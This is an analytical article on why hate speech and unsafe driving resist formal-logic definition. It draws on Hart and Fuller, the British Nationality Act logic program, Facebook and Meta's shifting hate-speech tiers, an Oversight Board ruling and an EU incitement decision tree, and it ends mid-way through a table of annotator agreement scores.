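# Defining Hate Speech and Unsafe Driving in Formal Logic

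## What a definition in formal logic requires, and why some concepts resist it

Formalising a rule or concept means rewriting it in a language with exact syntax and meaning, so that a machine can check whether it applies. Computer scientists have formalised tax rules, nationality law and parts of criminal codes, and they have tried to formalise traffic law and definitions of hate speech. A platform that judges millions of posts, or a company that must show that its driverless cars obey the law, wants a test that returns the same answer for the same facts. Hate speech and unsafe driving are hard to formalise because, although most people can point to clear cases of both, very few could write a definition that settles the remaining ones.

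The best-known illustration of the difficulty comes from legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", the rule fits on one line:

∀x ( Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) → Violates(x) )

A rule against vehicles in a park can be written in formal logic as "for every x, if x is a vehicle and x is in the park, then x violates the rule." Vehicle and InPark are predicates, which are basic yes-or-no statements about a thing. If both are true of a car, the car violates the rule. Once somebody has supplied these values, a program of a few lines can apply the rule correctly every time.

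A bicycle is harder, and Hart put it among the doubtful cases, along with roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. The formula gives a result for the bicycle only after somebody decides whether Vehicle(bicycle) is true, and it doesn't help with that decision. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, raises a different problem with an ambulance on its way to a heart-attack victim. Everyone agrees that an ambulance is a vehicle, but hardly anyone wants the rule to keep it out. The legal scholar Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected to Hart with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck has an engine and wheels, but it would stay in place.

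Hart wrote that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, where the facts do not dictate a decision and someone has to take responsibility for making one. In his example, a judge tries to escape that responsibility by picking three features of a standard car (normally used on land, able to carry a person, able to propel itself) and treating them as necessary and sufficient for a vehicle in every context. The definition is logically faultless, but it bans a child's electric toy car and allows bicycles. Hart blamed that result on the choice of features rather than the logic, since logic only determines what follows from an interpretation that somebody has already chosen.

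Fuller thought the trouble went beyond borderline words. He imagined a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and two men arrested under it. One is a passenger who has fallen asleep upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. A literal test would fine the passenger and let the other man go. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never determine any legal outcome by itself. That seems too strong, since everyone readily agrees that a ban on vehicles in the park covers an ordinary car, though Fuller's answer was that the car is easy only because any plausible purpose of the ban would exclude it. For someone writing definitions for a machine, the railway station is the more worrying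 example, because "asleep" is the wrong predicate even though it is about as clear as a predicate can be.

### Why a concept resists

Several distinct difficulties are at work in these examples, and they call for different repairs.

The mildest obstacle is ambiguity, where a word or sentence has more than one distinct reading. "Hate speech" may mean speech that reveals hatred in the speaker, or speech likely to stir up animosity in an audience; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* sets out both. In the driving instruction "slow down near schools and playgrounds when children are present", the condition about children could apply to both places or only to the playgrounds. Each reading has its own formula, so whoever writes the formula must choose between them explicitly by placing the brackets. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of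 Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) recalls an American appeal that depended on an ambiguity of this kind, caused by a missing comma in Maine's overtime statute, after which a dairy settled with its drivers for $5 million.

Brackets do not remove vagueness, where a concept has borderline cases and no sharp boundary. Braking becomes "abrupt" somewhere between a touch on the pedal and an emergency stop, but at no particular deceleration. The philosopher Susan Brison's definition of hate speech is also vague. It includes speech that vilifies people for their race or religion and thereby creates a hostile or intimidating environment. "Arabs out of France" might well do that. The Stanford entry compares it with "Only French Nationals should occupy France", which has roughly the same content in a milder tone, and which many people will find odious and many will not. Intimidation comes in degrees,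 and the definition does not specify how much is required.

Hart later used the term "open texture" for rules whose words settle the central cases but not every new one. He adapted it from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who, according to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, had used it more narrowly for the potential of words to turn vague in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. A word can work for every case so far and fail at the next. "Driver" was easy to apply in traffic law while every moving car had a person at the wheel, but it became harder to apply when cars appeared with nobody in the front seats. "Speech" plainly covers a racist chant at a football match, but it is less clear that it covers monkey noises, which contain no words. The Stanford entry lists them among the things that countries have punished, or tried to punish, as hate speech.

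Some concepts also resist definition because they depend on context. The same words or manoeuvre can count differently depending on who acts, where, when and towards whom. Stopping suddenly in a traffic lane is right when a child runs out, but dangerous on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. A slur may be abusive when it comes from a hostile stranger but not when members of the group it once insulted use it among themselves. The formal predicate therefore needs more arguments. Abusive(text) has to become Abusive(text, speaker, target, occasion), and the machine then needs facts about the speaker and the occasion that it may have no way of getting.

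The last difficulty is lasting disagreement about values. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, starts from an ordinary dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera. The two sides can settle it because they agree on how to use the phrase "painted in oils". For some concepts, people lack that background agreement. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that concepts such as justice, democracy, fairness and art resist operational definition by their nature. Hate speech seems to be another. People with complete information about a post can still disagree about whether hate speech can target a dominant group or only an oppressed one, and the Stanford entry treats the search for one universal definition as futile. People also disagree about how much delay to the traffic behind is fair when a driver gives a cyclist more room. That dispute seems more tractable, because they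 at least agree on what a collision is and can count collisions. A legislature or company can still impose a definition of a contested concept to settle what the rule is, though people will continue to disagree about the concept.

### The tools

Formal definitions combine small conditions into larger ones with AND, OR and NOT. A toy definition of a forbidden post might read: the text targets a group AND (it insults the group OR calls for violence against it) AND it is NOT a quotation in a news report. The brackets show that OR joins the insult and the call for violence before AND joins them to the rest. A threshold is a number chosen to turn a vague term into a yes-or-no test, as when "too fast" becomes "above 50 km/h".

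Driving rules also concern the order of events, which logicians express in temporal logic. "Always p" means that p holds now and at every later moment, "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later moment, and "once p" means that p holds now or held at some earlier moment. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign and a recorder notes the car's state every second.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
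|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | moving | moving | stopped | moving | enters junction |

At second 0, "eventually stopped" is true and "always stopped" is false. At second 3, "eventually stopped" has become false, because no stop remains in the record, while "once stopped" is true. The duty at the stop sign is then:

always ( enters junction → once stopped )

The car passes this test, but it would also pass if its only stop had been at a petrol station an hour earlier. Practical versions therefore add a time window, such as "once within the last three seconds".

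The park rule still covers the ambulance, because an ordinary implication has no exceptions. It needs to become a defeasible rule, one that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe how Catala, a programming language for statutes, handles this. The programmer writes a general rule with its condition and a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies, it returns the general result when the condition is true and an empty result when it is false. Ambiguities and gaps in the statute therefore show up as errors. An alternative is to rank the rules by priority in advance.

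Two measures help with the question of whether a formal definition matches human judgement. Cohen's kappa compares two judges and corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people read the same 100 posts and each marks 10 as hateful, but only 5 of those are the same, they agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, or 90% of the time. Two people who each flagged a tenth of the posts at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%.

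Macro-F1 measures how well a classifier matches a set of labels treated as correct. For each class, precision is the share of the items the classifier assigns to that class that belong there, recall is the share of the true cases that it finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If we treat the first reader's labels as correct and the second reader as the classifier, F1 is 0.50 for hateful posts and 0.94 for harmless ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.72. A program that never flags anything would also agree with the first reader 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47 and its kappa is 0. Neither macro-F1 nor kappa tests whether the human labels are right.

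### The British Nationality Act as a program

The early model for this kind of work came from Imperial College London. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated most of the 1981 Act into the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". The Act's opening provision makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force a citizen if, at the birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. In compressed form:

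Citizen(x) if BornInUK(x) and BornOn(x, d) and d is on or after commencement and QualifyingParent(x, d)

Two more rules define a qualifying parent, one for citizens and one for settled residents. This logic expresses OR by giving each alternative its own rule. The program checks whether Peter is a citizen by working backwards from that conclusion to its conditions, and it prompts the user for any missing facts. The user can also ask to see the rule that makes a question relevant.

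Exceptions rely on negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every way of showing Q has failed. This suits most exceptions, because it is natural to apply the general rule to people when nobody can show that they fall under the exception. It gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under the Act, a newborn found in the country counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". When the parents were unknown, a program using a straightforward encoding could not show that a parent qualified. It therefore treated "no parent qualified" as true and failed to conclude that the baby was a citizen, the reverse of the Act's intended result. Sergot and colleagues had to separate "nobody can show that a parent qualifies" from "somebody can show that no parent qualifies". The earlier conclusion ought to lapse if the parents turn up later and neither qualifies,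 but the exercise revealed that the drafters had made no provision for this.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months of 1983 without expert legal help. The full version had roughly 500 rules, about 150 of which were running on a small computer by that December. The team had expected a good deal of ambiguity but found less, and they could usually identify the intended reading where it occurred.

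Sergot and colleagues left several kinds of question to people. The British Nationality Act uses phrases such as good character, reasonable excuse and sufficient knowledge of English without defining them. The program assumed that these conditions held and included them in its answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the Secretary of State had discretion over a time limit, they wrote a second rule with the extra condition that the minister decides to apply it. Some questions about the parents' status were too complicated to derive, so the user had to answer them. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), a critical review of the system, objects that only courts and tribunals can settle what a vague legal term means, so a user's answer may produce a result that no court would accept. Sergot and colleagues claimed only to apply rules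 mechanically, and they had picked a favourable statute. It was largely self-contained and had no case law yet, and its vague words sat at the lowest level of detail, beneath a structure of dates, birthplaces and parentage, whereas in a definition of hate speech the vague words are close to the top.

### Ways to treat a vague word

One of the four standard ways to treat a concept that resists definition is to ask a person, for example by leaving "good character" in the answer for someone to judge. This makes clear where the judgement lies, but different people may answer differently.

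Another option is to fix a number, as researchers did for "unnecessary" braking when they formalised German motorway rules. A number gives certainty and is very easy to check. But it also treats two nearly identical cases differently if they fall on either side of the threshold, and someone has to justify where the threshold is set.

Another option is to allow degrees of truth. In fuzzy logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1, so a firm press on the brake might be "abrupt" to degree 0.4 and the gap to the car behind "short" to degree 0.7. In the most common version, joining the two statements with AND gives the smaller value, 0.4, and joining them with OR gives the larger, 0.7. Degrees fit the way people talk about braking, but somebody still has to choose the function that converts deceleration into a degree of abruptness, and a court still needs a threshold because it must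 either convict or acquit.

The remaining approach is to keep several readings open and work out the consequences of each. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) does this for parts of the Italian Criminal Code, using answer set programming. An answer set is a consistent collection of conclusions that the program's rules support, and a program may have none, one or many. For example, a program whose only rule is to choose at least one of p and q has three answer sets: p alone, q alone, and both.

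Italian law distinguishes snatch theft, in which the thief uses violence on the object, from robbery, in which the violence reaches the person. Dovier and colleagues encode snatch theft as a defeasible rule, under which theft with violence to the object is snatch theft unless there was violence to the person. How closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body is decisive in telling the two crimes apart, but "adherence" is a vague term that they think cannot be described objectively. Their tool therefore lets adherence take several levels and produces an answer set for each. In one real case, a man held a woman's head still while he took her earrings, and the court found robbery. The encoding gives those earrings a tight adherence, level 4, because earrings lock to the earlobe. If new evidence rules out some levels, such as a photograph showing a gap between a handbag and its owner's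 waist, the user can add a constraint that removes them.

Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge could reasonably accept a conclusion that holds in every answer set, and should look more closely at one that holds in only a few. This improves on a single threshold because it shows whether the verdict depends on the vague term. The tool can also flag contradictory rulings. A court in Bari held in 2022 that neck pain is merely pain, while Italy's highest court had classed it as an illness in 2008. The Bari ruling prevails under the maxim that later rulings override earlier ones, but the 2008 ruling prevails under the maxim that higher courts override lower ones, so the program records a contradiction. The method still depends on human choices, since a person decided how many levels of adherence there are, and the judge chooses among them when the evidence is consistent with more than one.

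### Deliberate vagueness and exact law

Lawmakers arguably often want vagueness, though all of these treatments take it to be a defect that needs managing. Wiles calls the vagueness of legal language deliberate. He notes that obscurity can serve someone's advantage, but also that the distinction between the letter and the spirit of the law makes the gap between text and intent legally enforceable. Hart gave a stronger reason, which is that human invention and natural processes keep producing variants that no drafter foresaw. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* interprets his case for judicial discretion as chiefly a policy argument about how officials ought to apply rules, resting much less on the nature of words. A statute that listed every careless act at the wheel would miss the next one, whereas a duty of reasonable care leaves the decision to someone who will know the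 facts. If this argument is right, a programmer who replaces "reasonable" with a number has changed the law. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) count general clauses such as "reasonableness" among the hard problems for AI in court, and they add that a judge may not decline to rule because the law is unclear.

Heydari and Leowald argue, however, that much of law leaves little room for competing interpretations, including deadlines, tax computations, eligibility rules and cross-references between statutes. Tax software is the clearest success, which Wiles attributes to inputs and outputs that are mostly numbers and reasoning that is mostly arithmetic. When illegal results occur, they come mainly from people manipulating how real events are assigned to accounting categories. Formalisation can also catch official mistakes, as when Catala helped to expose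 a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits. Linna and Linna conclude that courts should automate simple cases first.

Heydari and Leowald go further and argue that the exact part of the law can grow. They use the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent and explain it with the park example. Suppose a court has banned a moped because it is motor-powered and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and has ranked that reason above the fact that people ride mopeds for fun. A motorised scooter that presents the same danger must then count as a vehicle too, and a child's tricycle must not. An ambulance raises a reason no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision binds later courts. Each ruling therefore leaves fewer cases open. The argument is persuasive for scooters, but it depends on courts agreeing about which reasons a new case presents,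 which is often disputed in hate speech cases.

Exactly worded rules can also lead to disputes. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines the European Union's rules on how long commercial drivers may drive, which a digital recorder in the vehicle is meant to compute. The regulation itself defines "driving time", and the term has no obvious open texture. But the term has still caused problems, and disputes over computing the rules on driving and rest have reached courts in Spain, France and Germany.

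## Facebook's rule for which groups are protected

By 2017, Facebook had a checklist for deciding which groups its definition of hate speech covered. In June of that year, the American news organisation ProPublica published the contents of training slides for Facebook's content reviewers, who decide whether reported posts stay up. On one slide, reviewers had to pick which of female drivers, black children and white men were protected from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

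Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) reprints the two lists behind that answer. The protected traits were sex, race, religious affiliation, ethnicity, national origin, sexual orientation, gender identity and serious disability or disease. The unprotected ones were social class, occupation, continental origin, political ideology, appearance, religions, age and countries. Facebook protected religious affiliation but not religions, apparently because it wanted to protect people and leave ideas and institutions open to attack, so that a user could curse Islam but not Muslims. Other definitions cover different groups. EU criminal law on incitement has its own list of grounds, and some research datasets exclude particular groups.

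Angwin and Grassegger (2017), in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, explained how reviewers combined the traits. Reviewers deleted slurs, curses, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack when the target was a protected group. If the description of the target mixed a listed trait with an unlisted one, the target was only a "subset" of a protected group, and users had more freedom to attack it. Let t range over the traits that a post uses to describe a group g. Then:

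Protected(g) ↔ ∀t ( Describes(t, g) → Listed(t) )

A group is protected exactly when every trait in its description is on the list. Strictly, the formula also needs a clause requiring at least one trait. Without it, an insult to "people" in general would count as hate speech, because "for every" is automatically true when a description has no traits. Gizmodo summarized the rule as "protected + not protected = not protected". The Irish examples below come from The Week's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech*.

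| Group | Listed traits | Unlisted traits | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | race, sex | none | yes |
| Irish women | national origin, sex | none | yes |
| Female drivers | sex | driving | no |
| Black children | race | age | no |
| Irish teens | national origin | age | no |
| Radicalised Muslims | religious affiliation | being radicalised | no |

A reviewer deletes a post that insults black people, because the group is defined only by race, which is a listed trait. A post that insults black children may stay up, although they are part of that group, because their description includes age, which is not listed. Adding more traits cannot restore the protection, because the rule requires every trait to be listed. Someone could therefore insult black children in one post and black adults in another, and both might stay up even though together they insult every black person.

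Facebook's decisions followed this pattern. After a terrorist attack in London, the US congressman Clay Higgins called on Facebook for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up because it named only a subset of Muslims. When the Boston poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for seven days.

The formula also assumes that someone has identified which group a post is about. Donald Trump's campaign posts proposed a ban on Muslim immigration. Angwin and Grassegger reported that the posts broke the written rule against calls for exclusion and that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had ordered an exemption. But a person close to the decision, quoted in Colorlines' *The 3 Quotes You Have to Read*, thought that Trump may also have benefited from the subset rule, since the target could be Muslim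 immigrants rather than Muslims. Under the formula, the posts would break the rule if they targeted Muslims but not if they targeted Muslim immigrants.

The rule is more reasonable than the quiz answer suggests. According to a person familiar with the decision, Facebook left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and the default was to allow speech. The alternative of protecting any group with at least one listed trait would protect white supremacists and male rapists. But both rules depend only on how the target is described, whereas Facebook's public definition concerned attacks on people *based on* a protected characteristic. An insult to black children is very probably about race, while a complaint about French taxi drivers may just be about taxis. A test of the target's description is much easier to apply than a test of the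 attack's basis, but it picks out the wrong cases, as the clear predicate "asleep" does in Fuller's railway station example.

### Migrants, "filthy" and "filth"

Facebook had already created a "quasi-protected" category for migrants after large numbers of Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe. Reviewers were to delete calls for violence against migrants and generalisations that dehumanised them, but leave up calls to exclude them and generalisations that were merely degrading. A yes-or-no predicate Protected(g) could not express this rule, so it needed a second argument, a, for the type of attack. For migrants, Protected(g, a) was true for some attacks and false for others.

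Facebook then used grammar to draw the vague boundary between "dehumanising" and "degrading". Users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because the ban on comparisons to filth or disease applied only to the noun form. Reviewers can apply that test quickly. The distinction has some basis, since calling people filth defines what they are while calling them filthy only describes them, but migrants would probably not find it important.

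The category also affected how the subset rule applied. In The Irish Times' *Facebook failing to address concerns over hateful content*, a moderator defends leaving up a derisive post about Muslims by saying that its targets were also immigrants, which made them "less protected".

### Why a company would want such a rule

In 2008 Facebook's rulebook was a single page that ended with an instruction for staff to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who joined that year and reviewed about 15,000 photos a day, found this too loose. Before leaving in 2013, he oversaw the writing of a 15,000-word replacement. People differ in what makes them uncomfortable, but two reviewers using the same two lists should agree on whether black children are protected, even if both dislike the answer.

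That mattered more as the company grew. In 2017 Facebook had almost 2 billion users and 4,500 reviewers, and it planned to have 7,500. Reviewers had seconds for each post, and the company audited every reviewer's work weekly, which is only possible if each decision has a right answer that an auditor can look up. Facebook also preferred one set of rules for the whole world because friends in different countries read each other's posts. The trait test suited these conditions because reviewers could apply it using only the words of the post, without facts about the speaker that they mostly did not have.

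Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, defended the rules to ProPublica on grounds of consistency. She conceded that they "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" but said this was the reality of a global community whose members disagree about what is acceptable. In the same month Allan, the company's policy head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave a longer public defence in *Hard Questions*, which did not mention subsets. He reported that Facebook was deleting about 66,000 posts a week after users reported them as hate speech. He wrote that there was no universally accepted line and that context and intent often decided a case. He gave the example of the slogan "burn flags not fags", which could be an attack on gay people, a reclaimed slur, a call for political protest or, in Britain, advice against smoking. He also admitted mistakes, including one in which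 Facebook took down hate mail that the African-American activist Shaun King had received and reposted to condemn it.

The law professor Danielle Citron objected to Facebook's goal of defending all races and sexes equally. She argued that such colour-blindness protects those who least need it and takes protection away from those who need it. Her objection would apply even if every reviewer followed the rule perfectly.

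Reviewers also made mistakes. Later in 2017, ProPublica asked the company about 49 posts that readers thought it had misjudged, and reported the answers in *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*. Facebook admitted a mistake in 22 cases and defended its decision in 19. In six, the content broke the rules but no reviewer had ruled on it, and in two the company lacked the information to answer. Reviewers had deleted "Death to the Muslims" but allowed an image with the message that the only good Muslim is a dead one, although both attack a whole protected group in the same way. Readers picked these posts because the decisions looked wrong, so the figures do not give an overall error rate. The cases suggest that an exact test for the target of an attack was not enough to make reviewers consistent.

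### The repairs

Facebook's quickest fix after ProPublica's first article was to add age to the protected list. The rule then protected black children, because race and age were both listed. But Facebook didn't change the formula, so it still allowed attacks on poor children, beautiful women and Indian taxi drivers.

Facebook next changed the formula. The change log for *Hateful Conduct*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, includes earlier versions that sorted attacks into three tiers of severity. Tier 1, the most severe, covered "all subsets" of protected groups except those described as having carried out violent crimes or sexual offences. Facebook had therefore reversed the default for the worst attacks. One listed trait was now enough for protection unless the exception applied, which made the rule defeasible. The exception allowed users to condemn murderers and rapists.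 Later versions protected age only in combination with another protected characteristic and gave occupation "some protections" on the same condition. They also added an exception for content about less than half of a group.

All these versions still treated an insult to white people exactly like an insult to black people. According to minutes published by Facebook (2018), a policy forum had considered departing from that symmetry by treating gender differently from other characteristics. The larger departure came in 2020, in enforcement. Since mid-2019 Facebook had let software delete some hate speech without a human reviewer. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms the software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker".

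*Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) described the response, known internally as the WoW Project, for "worst of the worst". Engineers scored types of attack by the harm they were thought to cause, so that "Gay people are disgusting" now had a higher priority for automatic removal than "Men are pigs". Contemptuous comments about whites, men and Americans became "low-sensitivity". They still counted as hate speech, and users could still report them, but the software stopped deleting them automatically, which meant roughly 10,000 fewer deletions a day. This added a weight to the logic. A post still either broke the rules or didn't, but how hard Facebook looked for it now depended on the target. The weight answers part of Citron's objection, but somebody has to choose the scores, and Facebook did not publish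 data on how accurate its software was or whose posts it removed most.

### The 2025 rewrite

In January 2025 Meta renamed the policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it considerably. The policy had mostly protected all listed traits equally, but several of the changes made exceptions for particular traits. Users may allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, but not race or religion. They may argue for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender, or by sexual orientation if the argument rests on religious belief. They may also call for excluding people by sex or gender from places such as restrooms, sports leagues and specific schools.

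Meta also moved attacks between tiers, which changed who was protected even though the list of groups stayed the same. For years, the distinction between "filth" and "filthy" had helped separate Tier 1 from Tier 2. Meta now removed filth and faeces from Tier 1 and left "dirtiness" among the insults in Tier 2. Migrants are protected only under Tier 1, so they already had no protection against "filthy" and now lost it against "filth" too. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) reported training examples in which a post calling immigrants "grubby, filthy pieces of shit" was labelled "Allow". "Migrants are no better than vomit" was also allowed, but "Muslims make me want to throw up" was to be removed because it says that a protected group causes sickness.

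Some of the examples are hard to derive from any rule. "Japanese are all Yakuza" was acceptable but "Black people are all drug dealers" was not, even though the same document said that all statements about a group's behaviour were now allowed. After publication, a spokesman said Meta itself had wrongly marked one example as permissible, a post that applied a derogatory word for transgender people to a photo of a 17-year-old girl. Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, justified the rewrite by saying that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that it was a "farce" to call the new rules more neutral than the old ones.

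The wording in late November 2026 keeps this structure. Meta defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, on the basis of ten characteristics, which now include caste. There are two tiers, and their core looks roughly like this:

Tier 1 violation: severe attack AND (protected characteristic OR immigration status) AND NOT violent or sexual criminals AND NOT less than half of the group

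Tier 2 violation: lesser attack AND protected characteristic AND NOT a named exception

Further exceptions cover satire, self-reference, and quotation to condemn or report. This wording changes the answer to the 2017 quiz, since white men are protected and so are black children, because age counts when it appears alongside race. Female drivers have some protection if driving counts as an occupation, but the policy does not specify how much.

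### The German post

The exception for "less than half of the group" led to a dispute in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Before the June 2024 European elections, a German Facebook page posted an image of a blonde woman holding up her hand. The text told people to stop coming to Germany because the country did not need any more "gang rape specialists". A user reported it as hate speech, and Meta left it up.

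Migrants were protected against being called sexual predators, because that is a Tier 1 attack. But Meta told reviewers in internal guidance to apply the rule only when a post referred to more than half of the group, and to leave the post up if this was unclear. Meta found it unclear whether the text referred to all, most or some migrants. If nobody can show that a post is about a majority, reviewers proceed as if it is not, which resembles the negation as failure that went wrong for abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act program.

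Most of the Board thought this defeated the rule's purpose. They read the phrase, which had no qualifier such as "some" or "too many", as a generalisation about immigrants, and they thought such posts increased the risk of violence and discrimination before an election. A minority replied that the post neither stated nor implied that most immigrants are rapists. The post gave the address of an article on the German parliament's website about non-German suspects in gang rapes, and the minority pointed out that this article discusses with some nuance why immigrants may be over-represented in the official statistics. They also considered the relationship between migrants and crime a valid subject, especially before an election in which immigration was a central issue.

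The majority seems closer to how people read such a sentence, but any threshold fits ordinary language badly. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although fewer than half of all ducks ever lay one, and somebody who says it has no percentage in mind. A generalisation about immigrants can also do harm without the speaker having a percentage in mind.

The Board ordered Meta to remove the post and recommended reversing the default, so that a Tier 1 attack would be a violation unless it clearly referred to less than half of the group. Meta declined the recommendation in June 2025, in its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024). It argued that a reversal would restrict legitimate speech and could place an undue burden on users to explain themselves. But Meta already places that burden on users who quote a slur to condemn it, since it may remove their posts when the intention is unclear.

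## EU criminal law on incitement as a decision tree

A German prosecutor assessing the post about "gang rape specialists" would have to apply a criminal statute rather than Meta's tiers. Neither European nor international human rights law has a legally binding definition of hate speech, according to *Countering online hate speech* (Nave, 2025). But the EU's Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, of November 2008, obliges every member state to make incitement a crime. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the offence as a series of yes-or-no questions so that people without legal training can judge social media posts.

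Article 1 of the Decision, in the official text on EUR-Lex, concerns people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group or one of its members. Six grounds can define the group: race, colour, religion, descent, national origin and ethnic origin. As a formula:

Punishable(p) ↔ ∃g ( Targets(p, g) ∧ ListedGround(g) ∧ ( IncitesHatred(p, g) ∨ IncitesViolence(p, g) ) )

A post p is punishable exactly when some group g meets three conditions: one of the six grounds defines g, p targets g or a person as a member of g, and p incites hatred or violence against g. The same group must meet all three conditions. A post that mocks Muslims and calls for violence against politicians is not punishable, because neither group meets all three.

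One post complains that too few synagogues are on fire. It names no people, but the annotators recognised Jews as the target. Jews are a listed group and the post incites violence, so it is punishable under the Decision. Another post swears at left-wingers and urges readers to shoot them all. It also incites violence against a group, but political conviction is not a listed ground, so it is not punishable under the Decision. This second post is arguably the more direct call to kill, and it may well break other laws.

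"Descent" in the list covers descendants of Jews who no longer share the faith. "Foreigners" and "refugees", without further detail, are too general to count as a national or ethnic group, so the "gang rape specialists" post would probably fail at this question. Germany goes beyond the EU minimum by also protecting "sections of the population", which include refugees.

Zufall and colleagues left out the law's requirement that the incitement be public, since a public post always meets it. They also left out an option in Article 1(2) that lets a state punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order, or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. Few states use the option, but Germany's statute has a public-peace condition.

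### Where the meaning of "inciting hatred" comes from

The Decision does not define "inciting hatred". According to one of its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Framework decision 2008/913*, full harmonisation of criminal law is not currently possible because national traditions differ. Zufall and colleagues therefore took their definitions from German case law, which is long-standing and settled.

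German courts understand inciting as conduct that influences the emotions and intellect of others. The speaker must clearly intend that influence, and must go beyond rejecting a group, showing contempt for it or endorsing someone else's hostility. To incite hatred, a statement must be "objectively capable and subjectively intended" to create or intensify an emotionally charged hostility towards the group. The predicate thus contains two more:

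IncitesHatred(p, g) ↔ CapableOfCausingHostility(p, g) ∧ IntendedToCauseHostility(p, g)

One of these concerns a possible effect on readers and the other the author's state of mind, so an annotator who sees only the text has to guess at both. Inciting violence is easier to identify from the text, since the post must encourage others to commit violence, which includes violent expulsion and pogroms as well as assault.

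The hatred must also be based on the listed ground, a condition that Facebook's trait test left out in 2017. The offence does not cover hostility towards a group for reasons unrelated to race, religion or origin. The tree has no separate question for this condition or for free speech, although the Decision allows punishment only where preventing discrimination outweighs freedom of expression. Zufall and colleagues accounted for that balance by setting a high bar for "inciting", and they gave ironic and sarcastic posts the benefit of the doubt. These choices are sensible, but they tie the tree more closely to German law than its title suggests. A court elsewhere in the EU could accept every branch and still set a different threshold for hatred.

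### How well people agreed

In a small first study, prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre judged 156 invented posts under section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which implements the Decision. The posts had to be invented because prosecutors must investigate any real post that looks punishable. The prosecutors relied on their training and did not see the tree. Laypeople judged the posts either by reading section 130 and deciding directly, or by answering the tree's questions, from which the formula derived the verdict.

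The prosecutors agreed well with each other, while the laypeople who decided without the tree hardly agreed at all. Laypeople who used the tree agreed more with each other and with the prosecutors. This is the best evidence for the approach, but volunteers wrote all the posts to look like incitement, so it doesn't show how well the tree works on ordinary posts.

Zufall and colleagues then assembled 1,000 German posts and paid two laypeople to label them all. A lawyer answered the same questions for 101 of them. Of the invented posts, 13.5% were punishable. Only about five of the 80 real posts from court decisions were, perhaps because some of those cases concerned other offences or groups that only German law protects. Of the 425 tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting, about four (fewer than 1%) were punishable. A program that detects insults well would therefore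 be almost useless for detecting this crime.

Cohen's kappa varied a great deal between the questions:

| Question | Two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target group | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Listed ground | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Any inciting conduct | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Inciting violence | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Inciting hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
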